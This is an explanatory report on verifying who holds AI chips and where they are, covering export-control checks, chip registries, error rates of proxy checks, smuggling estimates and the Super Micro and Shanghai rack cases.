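# Verifying who holds AI chips and where they are

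## What has to be verified

Verifying AI chips means checking claims about the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence: what they are, where they are, who has them and who decides what they compute. Export officials need these checks to know whether a shipment stayed with the buyer on the licence. Regulators need them to enforce rules that apply above a certain amount of computing, and rival states would need them before either trusted the other to keep an agreement on AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) listed chip location among the field's unsolved problems because nobody could tell where a chip was, or who owned it, after export. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, has since begun to build software that estimates their location. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export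 controls, still has no central register of chips and their owners.

### Chips, servers, racks and clusters

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for training or running AI models. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100. US export controls target chips of this class but not the standard graphics processors in gaming PCs, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Server makers mount several accelerators, often eight, in one server, a computer with its own ordinary processor, memory and network connections. Racks, cabinets about as tall as a person, hold the servers, and fast cabling joins the racks into a cluster. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their computing performance.

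*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) adds that one entity must control it, and distinguishes the cluster, which is equipment, from the data centre, which is the building. One building can house several clusters with different owners, so an inspector who has found the building still has to establish which clusters are inside and who owns each one.

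Governments take an interest in AI chips because they are physical objects, and so easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make computing power governable. It is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip. It is quantifiable in operations per second. Its production is also concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating the key steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips of the relevant generation in 2023.

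The claim of quantifiability looks the most optimistic of the four. Sastry and colleagues wrote that outsiders can easily measure, report and verify computing power. Two years later, Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all of them relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking. There are also objections to the whole approach. Better algorithms reach a given capability with fewer chips, some dangerous specialised models need few chips, and developers have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. These objections concern how useful a chip count is for judging AI risk, not how easy it is to obtain or fake.

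### Five claims about a chip

People who speak of "verifying chips" often run together five claims that need different evidence:

1. **Genuineness:** this is a genuine chip of the stated type.
2. **Location:** it is at this place.
3. **Possession:** this party has physical custody of it.
4. **Control:** this party decides what it computes, and for whom.
5. **Completeness:** there are no other chips.

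Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, a reseller could buy real H100s for a data centre in Malaysia and then send them to another country. The chips would pass any test of whether they are genuine, but the declared address would be wrong. Moving chips to a place or user other than the declared or authorised one is called diversion.

Equipment can also appear to be in the right place when it is not genuine. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the men allegedly replaced servers that had already left with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. If the allegation is right, an inspector could not have told from the labels whether the servers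 were genuine.

Attestation is a stronger test of whether a chip is genuine. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about its identity and configuration. A verifier who knows which key belongs to which chip can check the signature, and a replica without the key cannot produce a valid one. A valid signature does not by itself reveal where the chip is or who has it.

Chips can be at their declared location but in the possession of the wrong party. For example, the declared buyer might sell its servers to a company that rents the next hall in the same building, moving the chips only thirty metres. A check that confirms the city, or even the street address, would miss this change of custody.

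The gap between possession and control is wider, and it is common in ordinary business. A cloud company can keep chips in its own building and rent them to a customer on another continent, who sends jobs over the internet. The company possesses the chips, but the customer has most of the control. In November 2026 BIS wrote this difference into its rules. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies based in China, Russia and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing, equal to about 750 H100s. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres to a pending export bill to address the same gap, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported.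 Before such rules, a Chinese firm could use a chip in Malaysia remotely even if every statement about the chip's location and possession was true. Knowing who controls a chip still does not establish what that party uses it to run.

Completeness fails when a company declares 5,000 chips, controls all of them, and has another 5,000 in a warehouse it never mentioned. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) early system relied on inspecting particular facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald give as one reason the agency missed Iraq's clandestine weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

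Completeness also differs in kind from the other four claims. They are about a chip that someone can point to; this one is about everything else in the world, and no amount of good evidence on the declared chips will establish it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared clusters as a separate goal of verification, and they divide it again, into clusters hidden inside known data centres and clusters that stand alone. They also give a rule for judging the whole. If a violator can choose between several routes, and a verifier would detect violations on them with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, a rational violator takes the route with the lowest, so the chance of detection for the regime is roughly

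*P*(detection) = min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …).

If a verification regime detects 95 per cent of chips leaving declared buildings but would find a hidden building only 20 per cent of the time, its chance of catching a violator is about 20 per cent, because the violator can choose the hidden building. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is approximate, since a hidden building may cost so much that the violator takes chips from declared buildings despite the higher risk, and small violations on several routes can add up to a large one.

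In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few plants make the chips and covert buildings may be hard to find. If a verifier knows how many chips the plants made, it can subtract those it can account for to find how many are missing. This depends on an accurate production count and an unbroken record of each chip afterwards, and it doesn't cover chips that left the factory before the record began.

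Avellar and Grunewald sort verification methods differently, into checks of end location, end user and end use. These categories suit export law, which covers where goods go, who receives them and what they are used for. The scheme has no separate category for genuineness or completeness, which matter more once the other side has reason to stage an inspection or hide a second stock of chips.

### Three settings

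Export controls are the setting where real cases already exist. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. An export licence covers a known batch of chips, so officials need to find out what happened to that batch. They mainly need to verify where the chips are and who possesses them, and now also who controls them. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, was close to passage in December 2026, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland).

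To enforce domestic compute rules, a regulator has to verify how many chips a developer controlled and how long it ran them, while their exact location hardly matters. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ of these a second, around 40 per cent of its rated peak, would take almost 800 years to reach that threshold, and 3,200 of them would take about three months. A developer that reports staying below the threshold is therefore claiming that it controlled too few chips or ran them too briefly to reach it. Checking this claim requires a complete count, which is hard to get because a developer can rent from several cloud companies at once and none of them sees the total. A 2023 US executive order sought to place reporting duties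 directly on cloud companies that hosted very large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Domestic regulators do have the great advantage that they can compel firms on their own territory to open their premises and records to inspection.

International agreements on AI chips are still proposals. They would require verifying all five claims between parties that cannot compel each other. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activity that takes thousands of high-end chips several months, partly because smaller uses would require more intrusive checks. They also require verification to work even against states determined to conceal what they are doing. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a way to test methods that such agreements could later adopt. Some methods will carry over better than others, because different parties will be trying to evade them.

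### Three kinds of opponent

The mildest case is the careless owner, who keeps poor records but doesn't mean to deceive anybody. Chips fail and technicians swap them. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at a US supercomputing centre, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, and each replacement would create an innocent mismatch if nobody updated the list of serial numbers. For this kind of owner, invoices and that list are decent evidence, and a reminder may be enough enforcement.

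Commercial smugglers forge documents and buy through shell companies, which is why Avellar and Grunewald think document checks alone would be meaningful only against actors of low to moderate sophistication. But because these smugglers want to make money, a check that a determined person could defeat may still be worth having if defeating it costs more than the diverted chips will earn.

A state has different reasons to cheat than a smuggler does, and far more resources. It can instruct companies and officials to support a false account, keep inspectors out of a site, and have laboratories try to defeat the hardware's protections. Attestation would stop most smugglers, but it depends on the key inside the chip staying secret, and Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted that key could fake the chip's location. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington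 think tank CNAS, warns that the security features on commercial chips are generally not designed for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Ansari thinks state laboratories could open and probe individual chips but that doing so by the thousand is economically implausible. He worries more that a state could plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. He therefore proposes that protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and other non-state groups, and that against states it should at least leave traces an inspector can find later.

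Other authors use different categories. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts, while Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation states. Schemes like these start from someone who is trying to get round the rules, so they leave out careless owners, who in practice cause a good share of the discrepancies an official has to sort through.

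### Proxies, and the two ways to be wrong

Officials rarely verify a chip by inspecting it in person. They mostly infer its location or who holds it from a proxy, an indirect signal such as an invoice or an IP address. A proxy can be wrong. An invoice records where the seller agreed to send the chip, and an IP address belongs to a network connection that may be far from the machine.

A check can make two kinds of error. A false clearance is when it passes a chip that someone has diverted or that was never there. A false alarm is when it flags a chip that is where it should be. How strongly an alarm indicates diversion depends on both error rates and on how common diversion is.

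Suppose smugglers have diverted 1 per cent of 100,000 exported chips, and a check catches 90 per cent of the diverted chips but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Diverted | Where it should be | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
| Cleared | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 alarms are right, about 31 per cent, although the check sounds accurate. The innocent chips outnumber the diverted ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them yields more alarms than a high success rate among the guilty. In general, if a share *b* of chips is diverted, the check catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the fraction of correct alarms is

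*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When the same check is run on a suspicious group, its alarms are right much more often. If smugglers have taken 10 per cent of the chips, 83 per cent of the alarms are right. If they have taken 1 per cent, as in the original case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for 90 per cent of the alarms to be right.

A cheaper remedy is to check the flagged chips again. If officials apply a second check with the same error rates to all 2,880, about 810 diverted chips and 40 that were not diverted will fail again, so 95 per cent of the remaining alarms will be correct. The layered approach of Avellar and Grunewald rests on this arithmetic. A cheap remote check runs continuously, and an anomaly leads to a video inspection or a visit. The gain in accuracy depends on the two checks failing for unrelated reasons. If a bad serial-number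 list caused the first alarm, a second check against the same list will repeat the mistake. The second check also cannot catch the 100 diverted chips that the first check cleared, and it wrongly clears another 90.

The 90 per cent catch rate is also doubtful. A catch rate depends on both the check and the opponent, so a figure from trials with cooperative owners may fall sharply once somebody studies the check in order to beat it. The consequences of an error also depend on the setting. For BIS, a false alarm wastes scarce inspector time. Between two governments, it could lead to an accusation of cheating, so Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with an ambiguous finding first ask for clarification and escalate only after that. For many of the signals in use, nobody knows the error rates. Ansari, for example, found no published measurements of how often power readings wrongly suggest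 AI training.

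## Sales records, serial numbers and registries

An AI chip's movement from the factory to a data centre generates commercial records. A contract manufacturer makes the processor for a designer such as Nvidia, and a server maker such as Gigabyte, Dell or Super Micro builds it into a server or rack. One or more distributors may then resell the machine before the final buyer installs it. These records already exist, so investigators usually start with them. A record's value as evidence depends on who wrote it and what that person stood to gain from a false entry.

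### What each document proves

| Document | Who writes it | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | A government, on the exporter's application | The government allowed a sale to the named parties | Whether the goods reached them and stayed there |
| Invoice | The seller | Whom the seller billed, and for what | Where the goods went |
| End-user statement | The buyer | What the buyer declared and promised | Whether the declaration is true |
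| Customs entry | The shipper, the importer or an agent | Goods declared under this description crossed a border | What was in the crate |
| Warranty record | The manufacturer | This serial number belongs to this product | Who has the product now |

Licences are granted in advance, and many sales did not require one. BIS introduced licence requirements for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil only in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report monthly, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The monthly reports may be better evidence than the licences because they cover the period after delivery.

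Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 8.5 per cent in fiscal year 2024 to 18 per cent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*, although few of the chips physically went there. Gao and Hawkins, in *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure*, reported that US lawmakers saw this gap as a sign of possible transshipment to China. Nvidia and Singaporean officials replied that many customers use Singapore as a central billing location. The revenue figures are consistent with both explanations, because Nvidia assigns revenue to the place where it bills the customer.

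An end-user statement is the buyer's signed account of who will use the goods, where and for what. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists what a thorough one should contain. The customer should state its role in the sale and whether it will use the chips, hold them as stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. It should also give the delivery and installation addresses and the headquarters location of everyone involved, and promise to pass the same conditions on to later buyers.

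A buyer who plans to divert the chips can sign these statements as easily as an honest buyer can, but a false statement can later support a fraud charge. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and CNA's *Malaysia probes alleged Nvidia chips moved from Singapore* reported that Singapore was still trying to find out whether they had stayed there. Prosecutors could bring the charge without knowing where the servers were, because the alleged offence was the false statement.

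BIS also recommends a second written statement, in which the data centre's operator confirms that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the building can run the servers. A buyer who invents a site then needs someone else to vouch for it. BIS calls it best practice for sellers to visit the site or hire an independent auditor.

Customs entries can contain contradictory details. In May 2025, a company called Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation carried in The Straits Times. But the form listed the product code for computing servers and a unit price of $264,108, which is far too high for a storage chassis and about right for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes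 the H100.

Analysts can search trade data for such mismatches in bulk. Ansari rates this method ready to use now, citing work that followed semiconductor flows under customs codes 8542 and 8419. The shipment to Shanghai had a customs code beginning 8471, so a search of only those two codes would have missed it.

Buyers' records are sometimes more candid, since they are not written for US officials. The research group C4ADS read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million. That is a tiny fraction of any estimate of total smuggling, so the contracts evidently capture very little of it. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that buyers often placed the chips in large orders for many products. In a longer report in September 2026, C4ADS (2026) combined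 Chinese government records with corporate data and trade data from Southeast Asia to reconstruct three likely routes.

### Warning signs and permits

BIS's guidance, issued on 13 May 2025, gives sellers eleven warning signs to look for. Grouped by subject, they are:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began, or has received far more since then.
- The customer has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language. Its only address is a home, although the order is too big for personal use. It shares an address, or nearly so, with a party on a US restriction list. The supposed end user's premises turn out to be a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
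- The consignee is a freight forwarder, a mail centre, a bank or another business with no obvious need for large numbers of AI chips.
- The seller cannot find out where the chips will be installed or where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, or the purchaser's address is in a country that requires a licence.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers, or a cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

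Some of these signs separate diverters from honest buyers better than others. Demand for AI chips took off after October 2022, so the signs about purchase history also describe much of the legitimate market, including almost every new neocloud. A lack of power and space is harder to explain away. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes prosecutors' allegation in the Super Micro case that the company buying the servers lacked the capacity to store or use such quantities.

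These checks also depend on sellers being willing to turn away business. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore, received a form of approval from Nvidia within four days of its founding in 2023 and later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, citing a significant risk of involvement in diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The November rule puts more pressure on sellers. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, Katten explains, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use.

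On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that all exports, transhipment and transit of high-performance US AI chips would require a Strategic Trade Permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Lawyers described a narrower requirement. The directive rests on a catch-all clause which, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, covers unlisted goods when there is knowledge or reasonable belief that they may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, the duty to give 30 days' notice also depends on what the exporter knows or believes about the chips' use.

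By the lawyers' reading, a missing permit proves little, because an exporter can say it suspected nothing. That reading gained support in late 2026, when the Malaysian government acknowledged that it had no specific law to stop the physical re-export of chips, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

### How many chips have been smuggled

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts extrapolate from cases that journalists and prosecutors have found. *AI Chip Smuggling into China* (2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged that smuggling was happening to a limited extent and might grow. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

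The CNAS model runs a simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. It covers two routes: shell companies that re-export small lots bought from resellers, and front companies that pose as cloud providers, buy in bulk and send on part of each order. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' stock figures implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and likely unreliable.

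Epoch AI, a research institute, started with public allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of the total has been detected, with 25 per cent as the central guess (a footnote gives 60 per cent as the upper end). The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

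For the second estimate, Epoch followed CNAS and multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each handled a year, which might be from about 200 to 12,000. After allowing for chips that bypass such vendors, Epoch got a median of 700,000. It combined the two estimates into a headline figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which it estimates is around a third of China's computing power. The figure excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers use remotely.

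The third estimate comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Epoch AI sets the three side by side, with 90 per cent ranges:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

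Tavenner cites a figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, which appears to come from ChinaTalk. If so, it counts H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips is lower. For comparison, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the computing power available to China, including what it rents abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

The three results are not independent, so their closeness is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's model of the black market. Epoch acknowledges that its range is narrower than either of its two component ranges partly because it averaged random draws from both. Its weakest input is the detection rate, which it based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. With everything else held fixed, a rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling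 as a rate of 80 per cent. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion on Epoch's list, and most of the allegations have yet to be proven in court. It seems safe to say that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is hard to be much more precise.

### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg traced one machine through its serial number. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank, using computing hardware as collateral. Documents submitted to Chinese regulators that month gave the serial number of one item. Bloomberg reported that the item was installed at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang.

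Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database. The database listed Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, as the manufacturer, and the model name matched Gigabyte's version of the GB300 NVL72 rack. The rack is about two metres tall, holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), had once said such systems were too big to smuggle. Shipping one to China without a US licence has always been illegal.

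Gigabyte at first refused to say when it had sold the rack or to whom, citing company policy. Three days after Bloomberg published its story on 27 November, Gigabyte's spokesman, Vincent Liu, told a press conference that the company had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte said the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that it did not know how it had got there, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte requires its customers to give written assurances against diversion. It did not name this customer, and it declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. According to The Rakyat Post, Gigabyte had shipped the rack as a sample unit with all the required export permits and had now asked the customer to explain.

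The serial number linked the loan filing, the warranty database and Gigabyte's sales records. Together, these records strongly suggest that a rack Gigabyte sold to Malaysia became collateral for a loan in China, but they do not show who moved it. The Malaysian customer may have sent it to Shanghai, or sold it to someone who did, and Bloomberg notes that such equipment often changes hands several times before installation. The rack could have been moved at any time in the year or so between the sale and the filing. Public information also does not show whether the customer knew, when it gave its assurances, where the rack would end up.

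Even for the rack's presence in Shanghai, Bloomberg cites only the filings, not anyone who saw the machine. A borrower has a motive to exaggerate its collateral, but the lender has a motive to check it. A made-up serial number is also unlikely to match a real rack of the right kind, although a copied one would. Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted Nvidia hardware to the site.

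Other equipment at the site was harder to trace. Shanghai Kezhan, which had received the "storage chassis", disclosed 32 servers there with H200 chips. Their model names began with a Gigabyte prefix, but the documents gave no serial numbers, so Bloomberg could not repeat the trace. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI equipment to raise finance, but such records cover only hardware that someone has borrowed against.

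### A registry of chips

In the Shanghai case it took a journalist to bring the records together. A chip registry would hold them in one place from the start. Several versions are under discussion. CNAS suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Ansari describes a fuller scheme that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, and thinks it needs engineering work but no new science. It would work roughly like this:

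1. At manufacture, the chip maker gives each chip a unique identity and enters it in the registry with the chip's type.
2. The server maker records which server and rack contain the chip. The first buyer declares itself the owner and gives the site where it will install the machine.
3. At each later sale or move, the old and new holders both report, and the entry changes only if their reports agree.
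4. When a chip fails or becomes obsolete, the owner records its destruction, with proof. Without proof, an owner could explain any missing chip by saying it had been scrapped.

An inspector can then work out how many chips any owner should have:

expected stock = opening stock + chips received − chips passed on − chips destroyed.

The allegation against Megaspeed came from a simple version of this calculation. Epoch AI, quoting press reports, says the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unexplained. The gap is a reason to ask questions, but the chips may be in storage or in transit, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. A registry would allow the same comparison for every owner, if somebody counted the chips on site.

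Some proposals would also register sites or clusters. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary eight-chip servers, to be registered. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that developers could still train large models across many clusters below that size, and recommends tracking individual chips too.

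The registry needs to identify both the box and each chip inside it, and to keep an up-to-date record of which chips are in which box. The number that Bloomberg traced belonged to a rack of 72 chips. A label on a chassis identifies only the box, and anyone can take out the contents or copy the label, as allegedly happened with the replica servers. An identity stored inside each chip, with a secret key to prove it, moves with the chip. The record has to be updated because repairs replace chips, and at the US supercomputing centre's replacement rate, they would put at least one new chip into about 28 per cent of 72-chip racks within a year.

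A company willing to sign a false end-user statement will also file a false registry entry, and the entry will look normal until someone checks it against evidence the company does not control, such as an inspector's count or a signed reply from the chip. If a registry had existed in 2025, it would probably still have listed the Shanghai rack as being in Malaysia. But it would have shortened the inquiry, because BIS could have looked up the last declared owner on the day the serial number surfaced, without waiting for Gigabyte to search its files. That owner would then have had to produce the rack or explain its absence. Gigabyte's customer has still not been publicly named, and Malaysia's trade minister has had to ask Nvidia who its Malaysian buyers are.

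Chips sold before the registry opens are the other weakness. Epoch estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled, roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025. All of these chips would start outside the registry. Honest owners could enrol theirs, and new chips would gradually outnumber the older ones, but holders of smuggled chips would have good reason not to enrol. For years, an official who found an unregistered chip would not know whether someone had diverted it or had bought it before the rules began.

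## On-site counts and inspections

Inspectors can test a registry entry or an end-user statement by going to the address and counting the machines. BIS makes such visits for exports of all kinds and calls them post-shipment verifications. A visit provides more direct evidence than an invoice, but it covers one building on one day, and its value depends on how the inspector checks each machine.

### How a post-shipment verification works

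Two groups of BIS staff share the work of on-site checks, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Export compliance specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments and request a visit. An export control officer then goes to the end user to find the goods and confirm that the buyer is using them as intended. After the visit, the specialist proposes a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying fully, and BIS takes no further action. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access or nobody could find it. BIS is supposed to put companies with an unfavourable or unverified rating on a watch list.

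Officers abroad have no power to enter a building without permission. They arrange the visit with the company, and in China with the commerce ministry, so the buyer generally knows about it in advance. The inspections themselves seem to vary. The Office of Inspector General found in May 2026 that BIS had not documented its process for end-use checks or set detailed procedures for them. An officer might read the serial numbers on a stack of boxes, or open the boxes and start the machines, and BIS could record either visit as favourable.

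The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and 54 took place before BIS granted a licence. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks. BIS had very few such officers. Axios (2025) reported in June that the head of BIS wanted to raise the number of control officers overseas from 12 to 30. If 12 officers did 88 per cent of that year's checks, each did about 135, on goods of every type. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 585 funded positions in the whole of BIS in fiscal year 2024. The legal news site Mondaq reports that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 would increase the number of control officers from 25 to more than 65.

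The Inspector General's audit covered exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million exports for a visit, or about one in 14,600. Most of the 9.35 million were presumably harmless, so the low rate matters less than how BIS handled the 642. The auditors found 99 still open in BIS's case system. Nobody had made the visit in 23 of these cases. Staff had visited in most of the other 76 but had not submitted the results for approval, and half of those had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases the result was unsatisfactory but BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list, so they could have kept buying without extra scrutiny. BIS management learned of the backlog from the auditors and has accepted their recommendations.

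The number of visits may be less of a problem for AI chips than these figures suggest. A few large buyers account for much of the trade, and someone did visit in the two largest cases of alleged diversion, Super Micro and Megaspeed.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant. The following account describes allegations from the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

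Liaw and Chang allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a specific figure.

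As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's own compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, helping to control what the auditors could see, and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

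Prosecutors say that when the company's auditors visited in August 2025, they saw thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro servers, which the defendants had staged where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. Some of the replicas were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department post-shipment verification in December 2025. Before that visit, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Sun then allegedly made false statements to the Commerce Department officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

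It is unclear whether the December inspection failed to detect the staging. The Justice Department describes the staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not give the officer's conclusion. Super Micro's chief executive went further, writing in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* that the scheme "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team" (Liang, 2026). He had an interest in presenting the company as one victim among several.

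Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty, but Sun later pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not settle what the other two men did. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that Liaw still denies the charges and that Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial was postponed to March 2027, according to Rubenfeld (2026) in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, after his lawyer told the court that a grand jury subpoena to the company might produce documents material to the defence. Super Micro has finished an internal investigation and dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct, Fortune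 (2026) reported.

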